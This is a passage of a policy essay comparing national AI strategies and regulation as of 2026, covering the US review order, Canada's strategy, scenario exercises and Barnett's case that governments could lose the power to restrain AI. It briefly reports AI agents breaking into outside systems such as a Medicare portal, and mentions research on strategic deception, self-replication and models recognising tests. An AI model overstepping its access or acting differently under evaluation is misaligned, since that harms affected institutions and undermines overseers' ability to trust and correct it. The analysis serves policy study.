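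The break-in at an Australian government website also shows that a government can go months without knowing about a breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Whether OpenAI discovered the breach late or reported it late, the government could not respond for about three months.

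Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Minor damage is some evidence that AI incidents will start small enough for governments to learn from them. But the June order might not have helped, because its review period comes before a release to trusted partners. A company that kept a model for its own research would have no planned release to trigger the review. The accord covers training, so it is better than the order on this point if the companies keep to it.

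### Relying on existing regulators

In the UK, regulators for data protection, finance, medicines and communications apply the laws they already enforce to AI in their fields. A medicines regulator understands the risks of a faulty diagnostic tool better than a new AI agency would, and it can act without waiting for a new statute. Japan, India and Canada rely on existing law in much the same way.

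| Government | How it expects to deal with harm | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators; voluntary testing by AISI | The law on developers of the most powerful models that ministers said in July 2024 they would seek |
| Japan | Existing laws; investigation and advice under the 2025 AI law | Fines or compulsory tests under that law |
| India | Existing laws; voluntary guidelines; a proposed database of AI incidents | A binding duty to test frontier models |
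| Canada | Existing laws; promised model testing | The online safety and privacy laws promised in *AI for All* |

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. CP24 reports that the country's 2026 strategy is vague about when new laws will come and what they will require. Ministers had considered banning AI chatbots for children under 16, but left the ban out of the strategy while they reviewed whether to include it in a law on online harms.

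The United States also does not yet have a federal law. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two members of Congress published a draft Great American AI Act at about the same time. The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework, but it is not in force, and Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal legislation.

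Correcting problems later works if harms arrive gradually, if someone notices them, and if the damage can be reversed. A biased hiring tool mostly meets these conditions. It harms applicants over months, and a regulator can stop its use and order compensation. But rejected applicants seldom know that software was the reason, so regulators need statistics or access to the system to detect the bias.

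A frontier model fits less well, because it can do harm before anyone uses it for something a regulator oversees. The four countries also import most of the frontier models they use. If an agent being tested in California hacked into a hospital in Manchester, a British regulator could investigate the hospital's security but would have little power over the test.

Courts are another means of correction. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't escape liability by saying its model acted autonomously. If such claims succeed, developers will have a strong financial reason to secure their tests. But compensation works only for harms that a company can afford to compensate and that someone can trace to it.

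Delay matters more when the technology is changing quickly. Australia was planning a law by November, five months after the Medicare breach. If the length of software tasks that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grew over that time by a factor of

2^(5/3.6) ≈ 2.6.

If Parliament took two years to pass a law after a three-month delay in learning of the problem, the factor would be 2^(27/3.6), or about 180. Existing regulators could act sooner, and the trend may not last that long. But a government that waits for an incident before it starts drafting a law assumes that the next incident will resemble the last one. Relying on later correction strongly implies a forecast that AI's harms will develop slowly enough for the law to keep up.

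### The case for waiting

Lawmakers who act early can easily write the wrong rules. The EU's compute threshold does not account for improvements in algorithms, and its rules for high-risk uses were due to start before the technical standards were ready. China's tests suit chatbots better than agents. The US House of Representatives published an AI task force report in December 2024, and according to Duball, Speaker Mike Johnson now says that technological change has "rendered obsolete" its solutions. If Congress had turned that report into detailed law, it might already need to repeal it.

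Johnson's example is inconclusive because voluntary standards can become obsolete too. A legislature can also require an agency to update a law's details. Early laws are not always hard to correct, since the EU changed dates in its AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force. Delay makes much more sense for detailed rules about particular systems than for a duty to report serious incidents, which would be useful whatever form AI takes.

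Supporters of waiting can also point out that researchers disagree about loss of control, the danger that would best justify strict early rules. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence for it only "weakly plausible". They had seven assessments of studies on strategic deception, the most for any property, but it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or imitating patterns in an artificial prompt. They had only two studies on autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help), and these pointed in opposite directions. They also think their sample probably favoured striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. This bias would tend to make the evidence look stronger, which gives the weak grade a little more weight.

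But they recommend sustained investment in evaluation rather than dismissal of the risk or short-term alarm. The systems they assessed are now more than a generation old, and the grade was low mostly because the experiments had weaknesses, not because models had passed them safely. The 2026 break-ins were real, but they are weak evidence about whether an AI system would resist being shut down or seek lasting power.

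Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are far more certain. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement opens by claiming that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The experiments reviewed so far don't establish this claim. MIRI relies largely on theoretical arguments about what very capable systems would do. Current experiments can't refute those arguments either, because no such system exists to test.

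### Harms that allow no second attempt

Critics of waiting usually reply that later correction requires someone who is still able to make it. Uuk and colleagues note that after the worst losses of control, people might be unable to detect the incident, work out its cause or recover from it. People might well notice an engineered pandemic, but a better law the following year could not undo it.

A simple model shows why reversibility matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the loss it would cause, *s* the share of that loss that later correction would avoid anyway, and *e* the share of the remainder that an early law would prevent. If the law costs *c*, it is worth having when

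*p* × *e* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is 1 percent and *e* is one half. If later correction would avoid 95 percent of the loss, the law is worthwhile only if the possible loss is more than 4,000 times the law's cost. If later correction would avoid none of it, the loss need only be more than 200 times the cost. Two people could agree on how likely a danger is and still disagree about legislation, because one expects later correction to avoid most of the loss and the other doesn't.

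This reply undermines the idea that governments should wait for strong evidence of every danger, because for some dangers that evidence would appear only when the harm occurred. It doesn't justify every proposed law. A rule that imposes a large burden and prevents little fails the test even for an irreversible harm, and a very large *L* can make almost any measure look worthwhile if nobody checks whether it would work.

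### Could the ability to restrain AI expire?

Governments that plan to correct course later also need to keep the power to do so. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that they could lose that power without noticing. He says that if the major governments decided further frontier development was too dangerous, they would have to prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and let rivals verify all of this.

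That is feasible only while training dangerous models takes many chips and governments know where the chips are. Barnett identifies 15 ways these and other conditions could fail and rates how easily governments could reverse each failure.

| Rating | Number of ways | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
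| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Better algorithms reduce the compute needed; someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

Improvements in algorithms set a rough deadline. Suppose that a dangerous model would need 50,000 chips to train today, and that inspectors could not reliably find clusters of 100 chips or fewer. The requirement would have to fall by a factor of 500. If it falls by a factor of *a* each year, with the same chips and training time, this takes

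*t* = ln(500) / ln(*a*) years.

Barnett's range for *a* is 3 to 60, which gives about 18 months to nearly six years. A government that planned to decide in 2032 might no longer have a choice by then.

Training a dangerous model could make later correction impossible even if the developer never released it. Developers make many copies of a model during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. If the model could automate AI research, it could also help find ways around the threshold, and restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less.

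Barnett doesn't think anyone will be able to identify the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to prepare now by taking steps that wouldn't stop AI development, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor what the chips compute, and requiring companies to report serious incidents and their models' capabilities.

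His argument is stronger than MIRI's forecast of catastrophe because it doesn't depend on that forecast. A minister who thinks AI will probably be safe can still want the power to intervene if that is wrong. The argument also applies to the nine governments' other policies. Canada's target of 60 percent business adoption would make a later restriction more costly, although Barnett's plan would let firms keep using existing models. American support for open-weight models makes it more likely that a dangerous model can't be recalled.

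The uncertainty about deadlines also limits what the argument can justify. If nobody can tell where the point of no return is, nobody can show that it is close, so the argument supports light precautions much better than burdensome ones. Barnett describes the burden as relatively small, but it would not be small for everyone. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep chips in a few large data centres that inspectors could find. An Indian start-up or a Kenyan university would then depend even more on foreign companies, and their governments may reasonably see that as a greater danger than the one Barnett wants to prevent.

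## Do the forecasts lead to the instruments, or do the instruments come first?

The voluntary review in President Trump's June 2026 order works only if 30 days is long enough to test a model and respond to the results. Officials may have chosen 30 days by estimating how long testing takes, or they may have chosen it for some other reason, in which case nobody needed to examine the forecast that 30 days would be enough.

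There are three main explanations for how a strategy's forecasts and instruments come to match:

- *Forecast first*: officials expect AI to develop in a certain way and choose instruments to suit.
- *Interests first*: a country's industries, budget and alliances determine which instruments it can use, and officials then adopt a forecast that justifies them.
- *Persuasion*: officials write the strategy to win over investors and voters, whose belief in it helps to bring about the future it describes.

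Anyone who wants better strategies needs to know which comes first. If forecasts do, better evidence should lead ministers to change the plan. But if the plan starts from interests, ministers will probably look for another forecast that supports it, and critics would do better to argue about the budget.

A finished strategy can't settle the question, because its forecasts and instruments will fit together under all three explanations. Changes within one country are a better test. Its institutions and industries stay much the same from one month to the next, so it is easier to see whether a policy changed when the evidence changed or when the politics did.

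| What happens | Forecast first | Interests first | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence about AI, same politics | Instruments change | Instruments stay; the stated forecast may change | Officials work the news into their story |
| New political pressure, same evidence | Instruments stay | Instruments change | Wording changes to suit the audience |
| Historians open the drafting papers | Forecasts came before the measures | Measures and budgets came before the forecasts | Drafters mostly discussed audiences and messages |

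### What comparisons between countries can show

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compares 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. It uses the concept of a *sociotechnical imaginary*, a shared vision of a desirable future that links a technology to a way of organising society. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea.

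Bareis and Katzenbach found that all four governments made much the same argument: AI is a revolution that will happen anyway, a country that falls behind will lose wealth and security, and the outcome is still uncertain, so national leaders must step in. They point out that this is somewhat inconsistent, because leaders have little to decide if the revolution can't be stopped.

The four governments described very different futures, though. German officials concentrated on manufacturing and constitutional values, and French officials on health, transport and the environment. The first Trump administration promised free markets and stronger American industry, while China's government wanted AI to help it monitor society and keep order. These differences fit the interests-first explanation quite well, since Germany has a large manufacturing sector and a one-party state has obvious uses for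 surveillance. But the governments may have shared a forecast of rapid, disruptive change and wanted different things from it.

Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that strategies help produce the futures they describe. Once a government has put money and its reputation behind a vision, the vision becomes hard to give up, so what began as an option turns into a promise and then a requirement. Canada's target of 60 percent business adoption could work this way, because a future minister who dropped it would have to explain why. However, they studied what governments wrote and did not measure whether any company invested more because of it.

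Some evidence about intentions comes from people who wrote strategies. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) analyses 22 documents from 21 European countries, all published between 2017 and early 2020. The researchers also interviewed three policy experts who had helped to write or publicise strategies, and one researcher sat on three drafting committees over six months.

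One adviser described the goals as "very generic" and said the aim was to create something like a political mandate for action. Another recalled that one country's president had imposed the rhetoric. Drafters wanted to sound ambitious but also to calm what one called media "hysteria". Bucher and colleagues repeatedly found fear next to hope in the documents. Belgium's strategy, for example, says AI could free people for family and creativity, and soon afterwards warns that the country may fall behind. A computer analysis of positive and negative language found the same mixture, but the software was designed for social media posts, so it is only a rough check on government prose.

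This is good evidence that drafters choose their words to persuade, but much weaker evidence that persuasion determines the instruments. An official who sincerely expects AI to transform the economy also has reason to write a persuasive document. Three interviews are also a very small sample, and the researchers state that they did not trace any effects on behaviour.

Strategies may also be similar because some governments had to write them to a deadline. In December 2018 the European Commission presented a plan under which every member state was to have an AI strategy by mid-2019. A government with no settled view of AI could easily borrow its neighbours' account to finish in time. Bucher and colleagues suggest that generic language also protects officials from blame if things go badly.

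If alliances determined what governments wrote, allies would have similar strategies. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the most recent strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries with similar scores into four clusters.

The clusters don't match the usual American, European and Chinese blocs. The United States is in a cluster with Britain and Australia, but also with Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia, Denmark and Italy. France and Germany are in another, with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. China's cluster includes India, Japan and Estonia.

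This counts against the idea that governments copy the leader of their bloc. It provides little evidence about the role of domestic industry and budgets, because the scores measure what a government emphasises rather than what it spends. The scores also do not measure forecasts. China and India share a cluster, even though China's measures strongly imply that AI will remain a tool for particular tasks, while India's guidelines fit almost any rate of progress.

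Antoine and Chalmers also report that the American position on their map depends on which document is used. They used the Action Plan of July 2025, but the same administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere. Some of what looks like a national outlook therefore reflects only the purpose of a particular document, which is a further reason to look at how one policy changed over time.

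### The American order of May and June 2026

The Trump administration warned in its 2025 Action Plan that powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks. Officials became much more alarmed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it, according to *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

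Officials then drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government up to 90 days of access to such models before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as the administration's most formal attempt yet to set up a voluntary review. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

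Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had spoken since the previous evening with his adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. A source gave a simpler reason, that he "just hates regulation". Semafor reports that the order's critics also had allies among economic officials and the vice president's staff. The industry was divided, however, and OpenAI supported the order.

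Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences: the cut from 90 days to 30, and the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

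The ban on compulsory licensing was already in the May draft, which Frazier and Rozenshtein quote, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents it as another change. The ban therefore can't explain why the president refused one version and signed the other. Sacks may well have secured it in earlier negotiations, as one source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* suggests.

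#### What changed in the evidence

Mythos is the best explanation for why the order was issued. Trump quickly repealed many of President Biden's AI guardrails after returning to office in 2025, but fifteen months later his officials were designing a way to examine models before release. The order's narrow focus on hacking also fits this explanation, because hacking was the ability that had alarmed officials.

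The president also faced political pressure in the same direction. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters urged him to make testing compulsory. But their letter can't explain why officials had already spent weeks on a voluntary testing system limited to hacking.

This only partly supports the view that the forecasts came first. The Action Plan also warned about biological weapons, yet the order's early-access scheme leaves them out. Officials seem to have responded to a demonstrated danger rather than to everything they had forecast.

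#### What changed in the politics

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes a political effort during those twelve days by Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross to revive the order. Executives at several large AI companies told officials that models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House couldn't put off a framework forever. Trump agreed once he felt that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window. None of the accounts of those days mentions a new test or study suggesting that 30 days would be enough.

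The arguments about the number concerned release schedules. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes Sacks praising the change because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR, so the final figure looks like a negotiated compromise.

There was a reasonable technical argument for a shorter window. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a concern that government testers might not keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. If the government had reviewed each of the six for 90 days, the average number under review at any time would have been

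(6 models / 90 days) × 90 days = 6.

With 30 days each, two models would have been in testing at once. In both cases, a team of fixed size would have had the equivalent of 15 days of the whole team's work for each model. If staff were the bottleneck, the longer window would therefore have added little testing, although it would have given people more time to repair the flaws that testers found. Sacks also said the order was meant only for large jumps in hacking ability, so six covered models in three months would be unlikely. The published accounts don't suggest that this argument decided the matter.

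Interests therefore explain the length of the review window better than forecasts do. They don't fully explain the outcome, because the companies that opposed the order got a shorter review but not the end of the scheme. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, thinks Sacks won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since the president signed practically the same document.

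Persuasion is the weakest explanation here. The White House had planned to sign the May version in front of technology executives, but the president signed in June without a ceremony, which would be odd if the document's main purpose was to impress people.

The order thus seems to imply an important forecast that perhaps nobody held, because the people who chose the number were apparently asking what the companies would accept.

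### Canada's late strategy

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, promised in September 2025 to publish a new national strategy by the end of that year, but it came out in June 2026. The delay gave the government about six more months to learn about a fast-moving technology, and those months included the announcement of Mythos.

Solomon had set the direction well before that. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, he said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on the economic benefits of AI. He also said it was hard for Canada to regulate when the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. Neither statement is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, since the first sets a priority and the second is about other governments.

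A year later the government published a strategy with detailed targets for adoption and jobs but few details about new laws. This roughly matched the minister's speech, so the public consultation and the extra months don't seem to have changed the direction much. They may have changed individual measures, but the final text doesn't show whether they did.

Solomon's remark about the United States and China fits the view that interests come first. So does Canada's decision to drop its digital services tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. American pressure could help explain why ministers were vague about regulating AI companies, but it doesn't show why the strategy was late. Drafting problems, arguments over money or a wish to study new evidence could also have delayed it, and outsiders couldn't have told which was the cause.

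Two of the programmes clearly came before the strategy that now justifies them. The AI courses for energy workers began in September 2025, nine months before the strategy, and the money for the job-matching service came from the 2025 budget. Officials may have had a forecast in mind when they first approved the programmes, but they can't have taken it from the finished strategy.

The adoption target gives a further hint. The government based it on a year-old figure, a week before its statistics agency published a much higher one. Ministers may not have known the new figure, since statistics agencies keep unpublished results confidential. But the government had already waited six months, and its main target depended on this number, so it could have waited another week.

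In Britain, by contrast, ministers now cite growth estimates 40 to 77 percent lower than the one they used to launch their AI plan in January 2025, but they have kept the plan and since added new funding. This suggests that the original estimate served mainly to promote the plan. The plan may still be justified, because even the lower estimates far exceed the cost of the measures.

### What would settle the question

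On the evidence, the United States would probably not have issued such an order in the spring of 2026 without Mythos, and the window would probably have been 90 days without the industry's objections. The claim about the window relies heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom had reasons to exaggerate their own influence or a rival's. In Canada, some instruments came before the strategy, but the evidence doesn't show what caused the delay. Nobody has yet shown that any of these strategies changed the course of AI by persuading people.

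For the American order, the most useful document would be an estimate by government testers of how long it takes to evaluate a model. If officials already had an estimate close to 30 days when Sacks called the president, it would be much more plausible that the forecast came first. If they had an estimate of 60 days and ignored it, it would be hard to dispute that interests came first. Dated drafts with each agency's comments would show who proposed the number and why. Historians may have to wait, because the public can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034. Agencies such as the Treasury must answer requests sooner, but they can withhold internal advice.

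In Canada, the key documents are the successive drafts of the strategy and the economic model behind the promised $200 billion gain. If officials ran the model after they had chosen the programmes, it can't have been the reason for choosing them. Cabinet papers can stay closed for 20 years, so interviews would be quicker. A researcher could ask each drafter separately which measures had funding before the drafting began, and which they would have dropped if they had expected AI to progress half as fast. People tend to remember their decisions as more reasoned than they were, so it would help to ask soon and check the answers against dated budgets. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The politics of AI governance* describes a Cambridge project that is already comparing how far governments turn broad ambitions into substantive action.

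Interviews with officials can't show whether a strategy persuaded anyone else, so researchers would need to know what investors and companies did afterwards. The EU's 2019 deadline might help, because it led some governments to publish earlier than they otherwise would have. Researchers could compare AI investment in countries that published on time with investment in those that were late. Governments with strong AI industries were probably more likely to meet the deadline, and investors may have been planning to invest there anyway, so the comparison would have to account for both.

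## Did earlier strategies forecast well, and do current ones provide for being wrong?

Whatever officials believed when they wrote a strategy, anyone can later compare it with events. China's 2017 plan is the easiest to check because the State Council put numbers in it. As DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows, the core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The State Council gave no figure for 2017, but Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cites a market estimate of 15.2 billion. From there the industry had to grow tenfold in three years, and then much more slowly:

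(400 / 150)^(1/5) ≈ 1.22, or 22 percent a year up to 2025;

(1,000 / 400)^(1/5) ≈ 1.20, or 20 percent a year up to 2030.

China's industry minister said the country's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) cites a government research institute for the 40 percent growth, which implies that the industry was worth about 860 billion yuan in 2024 and had passed the 2025 target at least a year early.

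So, at least on the official figures, the target was a success but the forecast was poor. Those figures are fairly unreliable, because the officials who benefit from a large number can also influence what counts as AI. The institute puts applications at 55 percent of the industry, and a software company can move into that category by adding a chatbot to an existing product. But even without applications, the total would be about 540 billion yuan, so relabelling alone probably doesn't explain the result.

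The State Council's technical bets are harder to score. It wanted "data-driven cognitive computing models with natural language understanding at the core", which came closer to today's language models than most governments did in 2017. But this was one bet among many, alongside swarm intelligence, brain-inspired intelligence and systems that combine human and machine reasoning. The State Council did not foresee that one kind of model would translate, write software and answer legal questions. It could hardly have done so, since Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, only a month before the plan was finished. It correctly identified China's lack of high-end chips as an important weakness, and the shortage still limits Chinese developers nine years later.

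Nobody has replaced the plan. Within five months, the industry ministry added a three-year action plan, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*, and the AI Plus opinions followed in 2025. The original plan probably lasted partly because it was so broad. A government that backs a dozen approaches is unlikely to miss the one that works, but it gives its researchers little guidance on where to concentrate.

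### Two European plans that dated faster

The British government's ten-year National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, stated three assumptions about the decade: that people, data, compute and finance would drive progress in AI, that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy, and that regulation would have to keep pace. All three have held up well, but they are so vague that it is hard to imagine how they could have failed.

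ChatGPT came out 14 months after the UK's 2021 strategy. Ministers had promised to take the long-term risk of AGI seriously, but they had no programme for testing the general-purpose models that arrived first. They improvised one in spring 2023, committing £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The 2021 strategy promised a report on how much computing power the country needed, whereas the 2025 plan set a target of increasing it twentyfold. The newer plan replaced the 2021 strategy after three years and four months, about a third of its intended ten years. The early replacement was partly political, since a different party had won the 2024 election and wanted its own plan.

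Germany's first strategy, from November 2018, contains a much more specific assumption. The federal government distinguished "strong" AI, with intellectual abilities equal to or beyond a person's, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems, and based its strategy on the weak kind. This was sensible in 2018, when a system that could recognise faults in a machine part could do nothing else. Language models fit neither category well, because they fall short of people in important ways but their developers don't build them for any particular problem.

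The German government updated the strategy after two years and raised its funding from €3 billion to €5 billion. The research ministry published a new action plan in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The failed assumption did limited damage, because one of the strategy's main measures was a promise of at least 100 new professorships, and professors can change what they study. A factory subsidy based on the same view of AI would have been harder to redirect.

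These governments made their worst mistakes about how general AI systems would become and how soon. The European Commission made the same kind of mistake when it expected human-like reasoning around 2050, a forecast it later abandoned. The governments were more accurate about what progress would require, such as skilled people and chips. Three plans are a small sample, but they suggest that a government can safely commit to training researchers for ten years and should be much more careful about committing to a particular use of AI.

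### What the British scenarios of 2023 missed

A strategy usually describes one future, so it is bound to miss some things. The UK's first scenario exercise, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), described five, which gave it a better chance of anticipating what happened. More than 70 experts helped prepare it in late 2023 for an international summit on AI safety. The government did not release the full set of scenarios until April 2025, and its own scientists rewrote it 14 months later.

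| Subject | What the 2023 set contains | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest progress | In 2030 AI still struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close human oversight | Models can complete software tasks that take a person about a week |
| Autonomous agents | A breakthrough in the late 2020s, by open-source developers combining narrow systems | Leading companies had been selling general-purpose agents since about 2025 |
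| Awareness of tests | In about 2030 evaluators suspect that one very advanced system recognises its tests | Researchers find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use |
| Advanced models from authoritarian states | They go on sale worldwide from 2025, at competitive prices | DeepSeek released a cheap, strong model in January 2025 |
| Agents causing damage | Open-source agents hijack data and computers to reach their goals | Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems |

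The experts mostly identified the right developments but expected them too late. Their slowest scenario, *AI Disappoints*, was wrong about software within the first three of its seven years. They also described agents breaking into other people's systems because open-source developers had neglected safety, but the actual break-ins of 2026 involved companies with large safety teams. A department that had used the exercise to write rules for open models would have prepared for this kind of accident, but at the wrong firms.

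The experts discussed larger models and new architectures as sources of progress, but said little about work done after a model's initial training. GO-Science now attributes the biggest recent gains to this work, particularly teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. The earlier team also gave some weight to a dip in public interest, noting that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for three months in 2023, but by October 2025 the service had 800 million users a week.

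The exercise also treated superintelligence as a *wildcard*, which the experts thought possible but unlikely by 2030. The 2026 set includes a full scenario, *Take-Off*, for something close to it. The Government Office for Science had left any largely favourable future out of the earlier set so that policymakers would have problems to solve. That made it difficult to test a policy meant to share the gains from AI. The new *Augmented Growth* scenario partly fills this gap.

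The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In 2023 the lowest capability score meant AI that only responds to requests under human supervision, while in 2026 it means AI that writes nearly all code. The scenario about AI replacing workers dropped from 4 to 3 on capability even though the newer version describes far more general systems, so a 3 in 2026 represents more capability than a 4 did in 2023.

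The 2023 exercise was still more useful than a single forecast would have been. The team warned that parts of it would soon be out of date. A department that had tested its plans against all five futures would have been partly prepared for cheap Chinese models and for agents that misbehave, and surprised mainly by the timing.

### Ways of changing course

Current governments know their plans will need to change, and most provide for this in some way. They differ in how much they have decided in advance.

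| Government | Provision for revising the plan or rule | When it applies | What officials must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A promise to "review and update" the strategy | No date or trigger | Nothing specified |
| European Union | The Commission can change the compute threshold for systemic risk | When better algorithms or hardware make it necessary | Set a new threshold, which Parliament or member states can block |
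| Japan | Revision of the AI Basic Plan | Every year | Adopt a revised plan |
| South Korea | A new basic plan under the AI Basic Act | Every three years | Adopt a new plan |
| China | Stages in the AI Plus opinions | 2027 and 2030 | Nothing specified if a target fails |
| United States | A task force to advise on AI policy | Once, over 120 days | Make recommendations to the president |

The Government of Canada repeatedly promises to adapt, with phrases such as "a commitment to dynamism" and "clear-eyed agility". These general promises don't specify what evidence should lead a minister to change the strategy, and they give others no basis for saying that a change is due. A later government could leave the strategy untouched until 2034 and still claim to have been agile.

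Fixed review dates, as in Japan and South Korea, are better because somebody has to look at the plan, but how much better depends on the interval. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, a compute threshold that starts at the right level is 27 times too high after three years. A government that reviews the threshold only every three years will therefore spend most of that time missing many of the models it meant to cover.

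The European Commission can amend the threshold without waiting for a set date, because EU legislators gave it the power to do so through a *delegated act*. This form of secondary legislation takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the period. Even a six-month delay would make the threshold wrong by a factor of only about 1.7 (3^0.5). The rule for when to start the process is weaker. Legislators told the Commission to act when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make it necessary, but they didn't specify how large an improvement that is, so the Commission could reasonably keep studying the question for years.

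A signpost with an agreed response would settle both points in advance. The Commission's first proposal for postponing the high-risk rules came close to this by tying them to the technical standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to pass another law or apply the rules without them.

### The American task force

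President Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force in early October 2026. It has 120 days for its work, so it should finish around the end of January 2027. Its co-chair Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the federal government's personnel office, argues that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst approach would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis.

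The record of earlier strategies supports him on the facts. A law based on Germany's 2018 distinction between weak and strong AI would have needed rewriting within five years. But the argument counts only against rules that officials can't easily revise. The EU's threshold is a number in a statute, but the Commission can change it without a new one. Having no rule also implies a forecast that companies' own checks will keep up with what their models can do.

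Kupor and other officials rely on those checks partly because of securities law. If a company tells investors that outside auditors have examined its models and that its board receives their reports, it may face legal action if this is misleading. That gives companies a real incentive to be accurate, but it protects investors. If an AI agent damages a hospital's systems, the hospital can't sue as a shareholder, and the company may have described its weak controls accurately.

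The task force is also better suited to settling an argument within the administration than to watching for later changes. Curi describes a split between officials who have encouraged some oversight, such as Bessent, and others who fear it would slow American companies, such as Sacks. One possible result is that AI regulation will be divided among several agencies. Kupor says the president's position is that "we need to win", so the members can discuss how to stay ahead but probably not whether a race is wise. Unless they recommend a successor, nobody will be responsible for checking in the summer of 2027 whether their advice still fits.

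### Testing four Canadian provisions

A government can find out where it needs signposts by testing its plan against several futures, but it has to include the ones it doesn't expect. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care took GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, treated advanced AI as certain, and kept only the three with the most capable systems. This is understandable after the last three years, but it means the department would never test an expensive plan for AI in hospitals against *Slow Burn*, the scenario in which systems stay unreliable and the public objects to their use in healthcare.

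The table applies all five scenarios to Canada's strategy. "Works" means that the provision would still serve its purpose in 2030, "partly" that it would serve some of it, and "fails" that it would achieve little or make matters worse. The provisions are:

- *adoption support*: the loans, grants, training and online tools for businesses;
- *job creation*: the 2031 targets for new jobs and for young people's placements;
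- *the public supercomputer*: a machine for researchers and smaller firms, due by 2031;
- *safety measures*: privacy and online safety laws, a label for trustworthy products, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests models.

| Provision | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption support | Partly: firms worry about reliability and liability, which loans don't fix | Works: good models are cheap, and many firms need help to adapt | Partly: about half of firms adopt anyway, and compute is scarce | Fails: most firms adopt without help, and subsidies speed up job losses | Fails: firms need no encouragement, and wider use gives an uncontrolled system more reach |
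| Job creation | Partly: AI destroys few jobs but creates few | Partly: displaced workers find jobs, often for much lower pay | Works: many new roles appear and unemployment is stable | Fails: entry-level hiring collapses, so placements lead nowhere | Fails: unemployment rises above recession levels |
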